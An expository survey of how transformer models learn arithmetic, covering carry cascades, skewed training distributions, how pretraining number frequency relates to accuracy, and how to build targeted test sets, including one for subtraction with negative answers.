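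In base 6, multiplying a digit by 3 gives a multiple of 3, and an incoming carry of at most 2 is too small to raise it to the next multiple of 6. The carry out of each column therefore depends only on that column's own digit. This isn't always true in base 8. Multiplying the digit 5 by 3 gives 15, which produces a carry of 1, but an incoming carry of 1 raises the total to 16, which produces a carry of 2. When several digits in a row have outgoing carries that depend on the incoming ones, a change in the last digit can affect the first.

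The models needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that base 6 would need fewer. When the rule changed to 5*n* + 1, bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones, as expected from the carry explanation. With enough data, the models reached full accuracy on 3*n* + 1 in all six bases, so the number of examples needed to learn a type of case varies.

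When trained on slightly too little data in bases 8 and 16, models erred more often on odd numbers with more consecutive carry-sensitive digits. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, but the result would be expected if long cascades need the most examples.

The same experiments show that a model can reach a low training loss without learning the rule. In bases 6 and 8, every model fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. When the set had too few different numbers, accuracy on new numbers rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or stayed below 90%. A model could similarly memorise the few examples of a rare type in a fixed training set, after which those examples would hardly affect the loss. This is an inference, because the experiment varied the size of the whole set and not the share of one type.

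### When a skewed distribution helps

Uniform sampling isn't always best. Charton also trained GCD models on operands from a log-uniform distribution, in which small numbers are much more common. To draw an operand, the generator picks *x* uniformly between 0 and ln 1,000,000, then rounds *e*ˣ to a whole number. Each length from one to six digits is then about equally common.

The test set stayed uniform, with 90% of its operands above 100,000. The new models did better on this test even though they had trained on fewer large numbers. In base 10, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 97.6%, and the number of GCDs up to 100 that the model could recognise rose from 13 to 48. Only 15 of the numbers up to 100 have no prime factors other than 2 and 5, so the model must have learned to recognise divisors that can't be identified from the last digits of a base-10 number.

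The change of operands didn't affect how often each GCD occurred, so the improvement can't be due to more examples of rare answers. Charton points instead to easy problems such as the GCD of 6 and 9, which a model can memorise much as children memorise multiplication tables. Both operands have one digit in about 3% of log-uniform problems but only about 8 in 100 billion uniform ones, so even 300 million uniformly sampled training examples would probably include none.

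Whether a distribution is skewed depends on the property being measured. The log-uniform distribution is skewed by value but nearly balanced by length, and the reverse is true of the uniform distribution. The balanced training set of Nogueira and colleagues also evened out length rather than value. In both experiments, giving shorter numbers a larger share of the training data did not make the model worse on long ones.

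*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) uses a similar distribution for whole numbers from 0 to *M*:

$$P(n) = \frac{\ln(n+2) - \ln(n+1)}{\ln(M+2)}$$

With this formula, 0 is about seven times as likely as 9, and including 0 is the main difference from Charton's version.

Changing the distribution of answers had less consistent effects. Charton made the probability of GCD *k* proportional to 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*², so large GCDs were less rare but still less common than small ones. The best model in base 10,000 then recognised 62 GCDs instead of 22, but the best model in base 2023 went from 16 to 11. The change helped models learn new divisors unrelated to the base in only nine of 35 bases. Combining log-uniform operands with this distribution of answers gave the best result, 91 of the first 100 GCDs.

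Making every GCD equally common had a different drawback. With the other distributions, Charton could predict nearly all of a model's answers, including the wrong ones, by taking the largest divisor the model had learned that divided both operands. This rule didn't fully explain the model's answers when the GCDs were uniformly distributed.

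## Relating number frequency in pretraining text to accuracy

Pretraining a large language model is too expensive to repeat for every distribution of numbers a researcher might want to compare. Researchers can instead use the fact that some numbers already occur far more often than others in the training text. They can count how often each number occurs, group test problems by how common their numbers are, and check whether accuracy rises with frequency.

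### Counting numbers in a corpus

The method works best when the model's training text is public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied three models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents. The largest was GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-Neo-1.3B. The researchers split the text at spaces and counted all integers of up to six digits. For a problem such as 23 × 18 = 414, they used three counts:

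- how often the first operand, 23, occurs
- how often 23 and 18 occur within five words of each other
- how often 23 and the answer, 414, occur within five words of each other

These counts don't distinguish calculations from other text, so they include the pair 23 and 18 even when the numbers are the ages of two people in a news story.

Researchers can now count how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs in a corpus by querying Infini-gram, a public index, instead of processing the whole corpus themselves. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used it to search the Pile and OLMo-mix-1124, the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, at about 30 milliseconds per query. A result of zero can also mean that the index was down, which researchers can check by running a second query for text known to be in the corpus. The index leaves out data from the short final stage of OLMo 2's pretraining,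 including any arithmetic in it.

An exact count of a sentence is a minimum because it misses copies with different punctuation, but an exact count of a number can also be too high. Infini-gram mainly uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, according to *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026). That tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a search for 23 also finds the 23 inside 1234. Starting the search with a space excludes numbers with a digit before the 23, and subtracting the counts for 230 to 239 excludes those with a digit after it.

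*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) counted calculations directly, using Infini-gram to estimate a minimum frequency for text of the form "x + y =" with numbers below 100. Direct counting becomes impractical for longer operands, since there are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 but a trillion below a million. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found little exact overlap between a set of four- and six-digit additions and the public data used to tune Olmo 3. Most long problems will have a count of zero, so the frequencies of their individual tokens are more informative.

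If a model's training text isn't public, researchers can use counts from another corpus instead. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used counts from OLMo's data to study Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, although the overlap with those models' training data is unknown.

### The performance gap

Razeghi and colleagues summarised the relationship between frequency and accuracy with a performance gap:

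$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent 10\%}) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent 10\%})$$

To calculate the gap for first operands, they found the model's average accuracy on all problems with each first operand, ranked the operands by frequency, and compared the top and bottom tenths. The first operands were below 100 and the second operands ranged from 1 to 50, with 5,000 problems for each operation. The prompts contained between 0 and 16 solved examples before the question. These are some of the results for GPT-J-6B, with gaps in percentage points:

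| Operation | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6% | 8.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

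A gap of 77.6 points means GPT-J solved at least 77.6% of multiplications with the most frequent first operands and at most 22.4% of those with the least frequent.

Gaps are hard to compare when overall accuracy is very low or very high. Each tenth contains a tenth of the problems, so if overall accuracy is *A*, the gap can't exceed 10*A* or 10(1 − *A*). With no solved examples in the prompt, the gap for addition could have been at most 16 points. The two GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J and showed a weaker frequency effect, but they may simply have solved too few problems for a large gap to appear.

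The researchers also tested conversions between units of time, each of which uses a fixed multiplier. Increasing the number of solved examples from 2 to 16 raised accuracy on converting hours to minutes from 19.4% to 42.8%, and the gap grew from 58.0 to 80.1 points. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these right and the gap disappeared.

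### Are frequent numbers easier to multiply?

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to reason about arithmetic should be about equally accurate on common and less common numbers. But a model could use a general method and still make more errors on harder problems, and frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply.

Accuracy could differ greatly between frequent and rare numbers even if frequency had no effect. Suppose the first operands were 0 to 99, which fits the 5,000 problems, and a model could multiply only when at least one operand had a single digit. It would solve every problem with a first operand from 0 to 9, but only 9 in 50 (18%) for each of the others. If 0 to 9 were also the ten most frequent operands, accuracy would be 82 percentage points higher for them than for the rest. The model's overall accuracy would be 26.2%.

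If the model could also multiply by 10, 20, 30 and so on, its accuracy would be 41.7%. The gap would be 72 points, as long as the most frequent tenth contained only single digits and multiples of 10 and the least frequent tenth contained neither. GPT-J's accuracy of 35.9% and gap of 77.6 points fall between those of the two imaginary models. Difficulty alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one observed.

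Addition has a similar problem. A first operand ending in 0 never produces a carry from the units, while one ending in 9 produces one with 45 of the 50 second operands.

GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between problems with 23 as the first operand and problems with 24. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this gap, because the two numbers are almost the same size and the problems need similar steps. However, this is only one pair, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

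The study also provides little evidence about rare numbers, because even its least frequent operands occurred millions of times in the Pile. The small models of Lee and colleagues could handle operands missing from training because they processed numbers digit by digit, but GPT-J has a single token for each number below 100, so it can't reuse what it learned about the same digits in other numbers.

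Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that other factors may explain part of the correlation.

### Controlling for difficulty

One way to control for difficulty in addition is to swap digits between the operands. The sums 24 + 63 and 23 + 64 have the same digits in each column, the same carries and the same answer. If a model did better on the version with more common operands across many such pairs, neither the column additions nor the frequency of the answer could explain the difference.

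Multiplication has few exact matches of this kind, so a regression is more practical. It estimates the probability *p* of a correct answer from the frequency *f* and several measures of difficulty *h*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln f + \sum_j \gamma_j h_j$$

The measures could include the number of digits, the number of carries and whether an operand is a multiple of 10. If β₁ is still clearly positive, frequency predicts accuracy beyond what those measures explain. The test can separate the effects of frequency and difficulty only if some numbers are common but hard to multiply, or less common but easy.

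*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested a different task, counting the characters or words in a list. It compared numbers up to 100 with the two numbers below and the two above, choosing only numbers that were at least twice as common in web text as each of these four neighbours. The four neighbours average to the number itself, so the common and less common answers had the same average size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more accurate when the correct count was the common number.

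This control works for counting because a list of 30 items is no easier to count than a list of 29 or 31. It wouldn't be enough for multiplication, where 30 × 17 is easier than 29 × 17.

McCoy and colleagues also compared two formulas of similar complexity. One converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The other multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31, which people rarely have reason to do. GPT-4 got 33% right with the first formula and none with the second. When the researchers chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers, the scores were 44% and 0%. Neither the difficulty of the arithmetic nor the frequency of the answers therefore explains the difference well. However, the result concerns how common a calculation is, not how common its operands are.

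### Common and uncommon answers

A model may also favour answers that are common in text. McCoy and colleagues explain this in terms of Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{problem}) \propto P(\text{problem} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model is counting a list of 29 items. Its reading of the list fits 29 twice as well as 30, but 30 is three times as common in its training text. The odds are then 3 to 2 in favour of 30, the wrong answer. If its reading fitted 29 a thousand times better, the difference in frequency would hardly matter, so frequency should have the strongest effect when the model is unsure.

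The counting result doesn't necessarily show that a model is better at counting to 30, because a model that answers 30 for any list of about 30 items will be right when there are 30 and wrong when there are 29 or 31. Similarly, a base model that leaves out a minus sign may be choosing a more common form of answer.

In another test, GPT-4 decoded text in which every letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. It got 51% of sentences right when the answer was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, its accuracy was 21% on probable inputs and 11% on improbable ones. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 in three other tasks, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that output probability usually matters more.

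They cite the study of GPT-J as an exception, where input frequency has a large effect. But small operands also have small answers, which tend to be common, so that study doesn't separate the effect of common operands from that of common answers. Its largest gap for multiplication, 89.9 points, came from counting how often the first operand appears with the answer. This is consistent with an effect of common answers but isn't strong evidence for one, because ranking by the first operand alone averages over 50 second operands, while ranking individual problems can separate the easiest from the hardest.

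### Uneven digit frequencies

The digits within numbers are unevenly distributed too. Benford's law, which describes many real-world collections of numbers, gives the probability that a number starts with the digit *d*:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers and 9 in 4.6%. The skew is much weaker for later digits. For example, the second digit is 1 in 11.4% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%.

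In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that digits in OLMo-mix-1124 closely follow Benford's law. They then tested six open models on seven kinds of problem, with each digit equally common in the correct answers. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up over 12% of the digits instead of 10%. When that model made a mistake, its first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

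They also asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to double the last number in a list, which meant identifying that number first. The model was more accurate at this first step when the digit it had to write was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9. In one case, it gave the last number as 1.81 instead of 8.26. The difficulty of the calculation can't explain this result, because the model hadn't multiplied anything yet.

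To see whether this bias causes errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1. In Mistral-7B's answers to problems about roots, the share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but accuracy hardly changed. Across four models and four kinds of problem, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.3.

Shao and colleagues treat the errors that the intervention corrected as causal evidence that digit bias leads to wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on linear equations, the intervention corrected 5.05% of all answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 points, so it must also have made about 4.4% of answers wrong that had been right. Any disturbance that changes borderline answers would correct some and make others wrong. The researchers don't claim that digit frequencies in the training text cause the bias, because showing that would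 require changing the training data.

Some number preferences come from training after pretraining. When asked to pick an arbitrary whole number, instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers and both ends of the range, while base models choose more evenly, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026). Round numbers are common in text, so pretraining frequency poorly explains why instruction-tuned models avoid them.

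### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the GPT-J study on OLMo, although OLMo's training text is public. The closest work is *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Countries mentioned more often in text also tend to be larger (the correlation between log frequency and log size is 0.62), so frequency and the correct answer are again hard to separate.

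The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on web text mixed with practice comparisons between countries, and varied how often each country appeared. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. When all countries were about equally frequent, this tendency nearly disappeared and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This is causal evidence that uneven frequencies produce the early bias, though the task was not arithmetic.

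OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through similar phases, but not every phase appeared in every task and model. Even late in training, the small models trained on uneven frequencies were more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one. Part of that gap may come from difficulty, because countries that differ greatly in frequency often differ greatly in area too.

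Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are less sensitive to frequency. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model scored about the same on the Celsius formula and the uncommon one, and used almost the same number of tokens for each. But its accuracy at decoding shifted text ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

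Current models can't have a gap as large as GPT-J's on problems they nearly always solve. GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.6% right on its test of long additions and multiplications, so dividing those problems into tenths by frequency would give a gap of at most 14 points. It is unknown whether its errors are related to number frequency, and no one appears to have published a measurement of the gap for any current frontier model. Measuring it would require problems hard enough to cause errors. It would also help to record the length of the working, which can differ between tasks even when accuracy is almost the same. o1-preview was 100% accurate when forming words from the first letters of other words and 99.9% accurate when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second task, which is less common.

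## Building a test set for under-represented cases

To measure accuracy on a rare type of problem, a developer needs test problems of that type, and even a large random test may contain almost none. In random six-digit subtractions, for example, only about one problem in a million has equal operands. Suppose the developer accepts any model that makes fewer than ten errors on a million of these random subtractions. A model that always fails when the operands are equal but is otherwise perfect will make about one error on average. Its chance of making ten or more is about 1 in 9 million, so it will almost certainly pass, with a score of about 99.9999%.

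A targeted test set, which contains many problems of one chosen type, would expose the failure at once. A hundred subtractions with equal operands would be enough.

### Choosing case types and generating problems

The case types that are rarest in the training set are natural candidates for the test set, including rare combinations of common properties. Other cases can test for suspected shortcuts. For example, Baeumel and colleagues used sums whose tens digits add to 9 to test for one-column lookahead.

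Constructing the problems directly is better than filtering random ones. Collecting 1,000 six-digit subtractions with equal operands by filtering would take about a billion random problems. A program can instead draw one number and use it twice. For a cascade, it can choose the digits column by column, with a pair that sums to 10 or more where the carry starts and a pair that sums to 9 wherever the carry passes through. Giving every case type the same number of problems makes the scores about equally precise.

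Each case type also needs a comparison group that matches it in other ways. For example, 555 + 446 and 567 + 876 have operands of the same length and carry in all three columns, but only the first has a cascade. If a model does worse on problems like the first, neither length nor the number of carries can explain the difference.

Finally, the test should leave out any problem the model saw in training. This can be impossible for case types with very few possible problems. Lee and colleagues trained on every addition of two one-digit numbers, so a test on those problems could not show whether the model calculated the answers or memorized them.

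Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, divided three-digit additions into five case types that cover the whole dataset. Each type's share, listed below, follows from the rule used to generate the dataset, which required sums below 1,000.

| Case type | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| No carry | 33.2% |
| Carry from the tens only | 22.3% |
| Carry from the units only | 22.3% |
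| Separate carries from the units and tens | 18.2% |
| Carry from the units that passes through the tens | 4.0% |

A model that failed on every cascade but got everything else right would still score 96% on random problems from this dataset. On a test set with equal numbers of each type, it would score 80%, and scoring each type separately would show that all the errors were on cascades.

### How many problems each case type needs

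A perfect score on a small test can still be consistent with a substantial failure rate. If a model fails on a share *p* of the problems of some type, its chance of getting *n* independent problems right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If the failure rate were higher than the approximation gives, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance.

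| Problems, all correct | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not useful |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

A random test of a million subtractions might include only one with equal operands. Even if the model gets it right, its failure rate on that type could still be as high as 95%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored perfectly at most lengths of addition and multiplication, but each score came from only 20 problems, so its failure rate at any one of those lengths could be as high as 14%.

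Other formulas apply when a model makes some errors. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on up to 100 additions at each length and reported 95% Wilson intervals, which work with or without errors. For 100 correct answers out of 100, the basic Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the error rate. This is slightly higher than the 3% given by the rule of three, partly because the Wilson interval also has a lower limit. The researchers also adjusted their intervals for the grouping of problems into batches.

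Repeating a test problem is less informative than adding a new one. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked models to add numbers written in made-up symbols, using the same five sums ten times each in every condition. Fifty correct answers would put the failure rate on those five sums at no more than about 6%. For new sums, the sample size is closer to five, so the limit would be 45%.

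### Varying the wording

A model's accuracy also depends on how the prompt presents the problem. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of additions written as bare calculations and placed inside short stories. It solved 91.4% of five-digit sums as bare calculations and 98.0% in stories. For 16-digit sums, it solved 67.9% as bare calculations and 80.4% in stories.

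Adding the rules of column addition and worked examples to the prompt lowered the same model's score for handling carries from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the examples.

Differences in accuracy between prompt wordings are large enough to hide a difference between case types or be mistaken for one. A developer can avoid this by writing several versions of the prompt, such as "325 − 329 =" and "What is 325 minus 329?", and using every version with every case type.

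The temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, should also stay the same. Researchers often use temperatures of 0.7 and 0.8, at which some errors come from this random choice, so running the test at 0 as well is useful.

### Scoring parts of the answer

A score for the whole answer measures how often the model fails, but not how it fails. A subtraction test can score the sign, the magnitude and each digit separately.

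Zhao and colleagues score a model's answer by comparing it with the correct one digit by digit, starting from the units, after adding zeros to the left of the shorter number. If a model answers 901 to 555 + 446, the program compares 0901 with 1001. The units and tens are right but the hundreds and thousands are wrong, which suggests that the model did not carry the 1 into the hundreds.

This method can exaggerate an error if the model leaves out a digit. If the correct answer is 12345 and the model writes 1245, the last two digits match but the other three count as wrong. Recording whether the model's answer has the right length helps identify such cases.

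The size of an error can also help show what went wrong. Kruthoff switched off the last feed-forward layer of small trained models, expecting this to stop them from adding carries. On problems with separate carries from the units and tens, only 1% of the tens digits were correct. Adding 1 to each tens digit raised this to 99%, so the models were still adding the two digits in the column and had only left out the carry.

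Code is the safest way to do this scoring. Yan and colleagues used another language model, Phi-4, to judge whether solutions added the digits in each position correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.8% on this measure, although 99.8% of its final answers were correct. A correct answer can't contain a wrong digit, so Phi-4 must have either made mistakes or marked something else, such as missing steps in the written working.

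### Boundary sets and contrast pairs

A boundary set contains problems at the extreme of some property or near a point where the answer changes abruptly. Zhao and colleagues tested their addition models on three such types of case: maximal carries, operands with the same first two digits, and sums near a multiple of 1,000. With four operands, the largest possible carry is 3. To produce it in every column, the units digits must sum to at least 30, and the tens digits and hundreds digits must each sum to at least 27, since the incoming carry adds 3. An example is 978 + 889 + 999 + 897 = 3763.

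Accuracy on these sets was 99.48%, 99.15% and 97.22% with three operands, and about 95% to 97% with four. The researchers give the models' ordinary accuracy only as above 97%, so the size of any drop is uncertain. The drop was between 1.8 and 4.8 points for four operands with maximal carries (95.17%), and there may have been no drop for four operands with the same first two digits (97.07%).

A targeted test therefore doesn't always reveal a large gap, although their sorting model's accuracy fell from 100% to below 10% on lists of numbers with different lengths. A small gap is still a useful result, because it shows that the model can handle that type of case even though it is rare.

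Contrast pairs isolate the effect of a single digit. For a task comparing four-digit numbers, Zhao and colleagues drew one number at random and changed one digit to get the other, as in 9157 and 1157 or 5350 and 5354. This gave them a separate test for each digit position.

Early in training, the model temporarily got worse at pairs that differed only in the thousands digit. It was learning to answer "=" when digits matched, and the other three digits of these pairs matched. This decline did not show up on test problems drawn the same way as the training set, where accuracy improved at about the same time regardless of how many leading digits had to match.

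They used a similar idea to study sorting. In the list 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, 6589 comes before 6682 by hundreds digit but after it by units digit. Swapping their units digits gives 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999, where both digits give the same order. The model mixed up digits from different numbers in 6.6% of the lists where the two orders conflicted and 3.6% of the lists where they agreed.

The same approach works for arithmetic. The problems 555 − 554 and 555 − 556 differ in one digit but have answers with opposite signs. A model that ignores the last column gives both answers the same sign, so it gets half the signs right. If a pair counts only when both signs are right, the model scores zero.

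### Tests that share the training set's omissions

Researchers often generate one set of problems and divide it into training and test sets. Every test problem is then new to the model, but any type of case that the generator excludes is missing from both sets. For example, Lumbantobing and Situngkir trained a model without negative answers, and their test set had none either.

Kruthoff's requirement that sums stay below 1,000 removes nearly half of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. Neither the training set nor the test set had any four-digit answers, so perfect accuracy on the test is no evidence that the model could solve 600 + 700.

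A dataset can be balanced for one property and still under-represent some cases of another. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes, simple models that read a property from a language model's internal activations. Their main dataset had 1,000 additions for each operand length from two to ten digits. For subtraction, however, they used only problems *a* − *b* in which *a* was larger than *b*.

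They concluded that language models behave similarly on subtraction and addition, but their evidence covers only positive answers. Other answers would have been difficult to include because the probes predicted the logarithm of a number, and zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) argues that no finite set of correct answers can show that a model has learned a rule. It uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of "quus", a made-up operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only seen results for numbers below 57 can't tell whether the operation is addition or quus. In the paper's addition experiment, the models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

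The argument also applies to targeted tests, since they are finite. But a test can rule out a particular wrong rule if it includes problems on which that rule gives the wrong answer. For example, subtractions with equal operands can expose the shortcut of writing a minus sign unless the first operand is larger.

### Testing the order of the operands

Yan and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) generated 100,000 additions for their diagnostic, with operands up to 2⁶⁴ and both orders of every pair. The two operands always had the same length, except for numbers below 100 and some very large ones, so the set appears to have no problems like 7 + 48,213.

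According to the paper's summary, 12 models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% with ordinary digits, and models gave a correct answer in one order but not the other for up to 20% of pairs. That 20% is close to the average for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which had rates of 14.9%, 23.8% and 26.6% at temperature 0. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B had a rate of 1.6% at temperature 0.7, where a pair was counted if it had at least five matching results out of ten.

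These rates are hard to interpret without the models' ordinary accuracy. If a model gets a share *a* of problems right and its errors in the two orders are independent, it gets A + B right and B + A wrong in a share *a*(1 − *a*) of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy of 43.3% gives an expected rate of 24.6%, compared with 26.6% observed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the expected rate is 14.1% and the observed rate 14.9%. The comparison is approximate because the accuracies come from runs at a different temperature. The paper's text also suggests the count may include pairs in which only A + B is wrong, which would double the expected rates.

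The small models did not treat the two orders as the same problem, but their inconsistency rates were high mainly because they made many errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of problems right, so it could have been inconsistent on at most 0.4% of pairs.

To test whether a model can learn that order doesn't matter, a researcher has to control which orders appear in its training data. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) trained on one order of a set of numbers and kept other orders for the test.

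### Replacing digits with symbols

In their diagnostic, Yan and colleagues also replaced each digit with a letter. The prompt gave the full addition table for the letters and two worked examples. For instance, if *d* stands for 1, *a* for 2 and *e* for 6, the table includes e + e = da. Yan and colleagues report in their summary that accuracy fell to 7.5% or less, but their detailed results include several higher scores. This table compares some of them with the results of De Leeuw and colleagues, who replaced digits with meaningless strings of letters and told the model which digit each string represented.

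| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters with an addition table | Strings with a key to the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2% | 56.0% | not tested |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of applying a general rule. Someone who understands column addition should be able to use it with any ten symbols. But the last column of the table shows that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could add numbers in an unfamiliar notation when they could translate it back into digits.

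The two tests aren't directly comparable. De Leeuw and colleagues used only five sums, with operands of three to five digits, and accepted answers in digits, while the other test had operands of up to 20 digits and required answers in letters. Longer sums give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that handled each column correctly 95% of the time would get only 57% of 11-digit sums right, and at 80% per column it would get 9%.

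Other results suggest that the notation itself causes errors. De Leeuw and colleagues used ordinary words as symbols, so that a sum could look like a question about the capital of France. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same five sums fell to 40%. Yan and colleagues used digits to stand for other digits. Qwen2.5-7B got only 1.3% of the shortest sums right, compared with 55% when letters stood for the digits. The symbols were familiar, but their usual meanings conflicted with the new ones.

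A low score on sums that use unfamiliar symbols in place of digits shows that a model can't reliably transfer its skill to a new notation, but not that it lacks a general method for adding ordinary digits. A better test would give the model the same sums in digits, in symbols with a key matching them to digits, and in symbols with only an addition table. Asking the model to translate the symbols into digits without adding them would show how many errors come from translation.

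## Testing subtraction with negative answers

Swapping the two numbers in a subtraction changes only the sign of the answer, so 8 − 3 is 5 and 3 − 8 is −5. Jobanputra and colleagues used this contrast to test eight base models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. They used equal numbers of problems with positive and negative answers, put each problem in five prompt formats, and tested addition in the same way.

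Qwen3-8B scored close to 100% on addition but about 57% on subtraction. OLMo-2-32B scored above 99% on addition and about 56% on subtraction. Splitting the subtraction problems by the sign of the answer explains the low scores. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3-70B were nearly perfect when the answer was positive, but got less than 5% right when it was negative.

The same gap appeared when the researchers rewrote *a* − *b* as −*b* + *a*, so that 3 − 8 became −8 + 3. It also appeared with numbers that take two or three tokens, although the models made more errors on those overall.

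Qwen3-8B's score of 57% doesn't quite match the test as described. The model got 4.44% of the negative answers right, so its score on a balanced set can't be above (100 + 4.44)/2 = 52.2%. The researchers say they left out problems with equal operands, such as 4 − 4, but including all ten would explain the 57%. The model would then have solved 45 problems with positive answers, 2 with negative answers and 10 with equal operands, or 57 out of 100.

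The tests of Qwen and Gemma were also small. The researchers wanted each operand to be a single token, which limited these models to the numbers 0 to 9. Only 45 pairs give a negative answer, so five prompt formats produced 225 answers. These pairs cover every single-digit case, but none involves a borrow once the operands are swapped. Llama and OLMo have single tokens for numbers up to 999, and the researchers tested them on 2,000 problems in each format.

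### How often only the minus sign is missing

The researchers conclude that base models often get the right magnitude but leave out the minus sign. They checked this by rescoring the negative-answer problems while ignoring the sign. The table gives both scores in percent, with no solved examples in the prompt and with five. The last column gives scores for the instruction-tuned versions, with the sign required and no examples.

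| Model | No examples | No examples, ignoring sign | Five examples | Five examples, ignoring sign | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.33 | 24.89 | 0.00 | 95.56 | 100.00 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.67 | 33.78 | 0.00 | 92.00 | 100.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.13 | 33.51 | 31.46 | 87.72 | 91.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.22 | 49.11 | 1.52 | 90.71 | 99.91 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.70 | 95.55 | 18.97 | 99.09 | 99.54 |
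| OLMo-2-32B | 13.65 | 96.55 | 5.09 | 94.51 | 88.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.44 | 36.89 | 4.89 | 96.44 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.44 | 72.44 | 55.11 | 90.67 | 100.00 |

Without examples, the conclusion holds clearly only for the two OLMo models. A missing minus sign accounts for about 95% of their errors, but less than half of each of the other six models' errors. Qwen3-14B gave 80 wrong answers out of 225, and only 18 of those 80 had the right magnitude. Gemma-2-9B scored 24.89%, barely better than the 20% it would get by always answering 1, which is the right magnitude for 9 of the 45 pairs.

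Jobanputra and colleagues don't break down the other wrong answers. Some may come from trouble with the prompt format, since Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B also did poorly on addition. This explanation is less likely for Llama-3-70B, which was nearly perfect on positive answers in the same formats but gave the right magnitude for only 49% of the negative ones.

With five solved examples in the prompt, all eight models found the right magnitude at least 87% of the time. Between 79% and 99% of each model's errors came from leaving out the minus sign.

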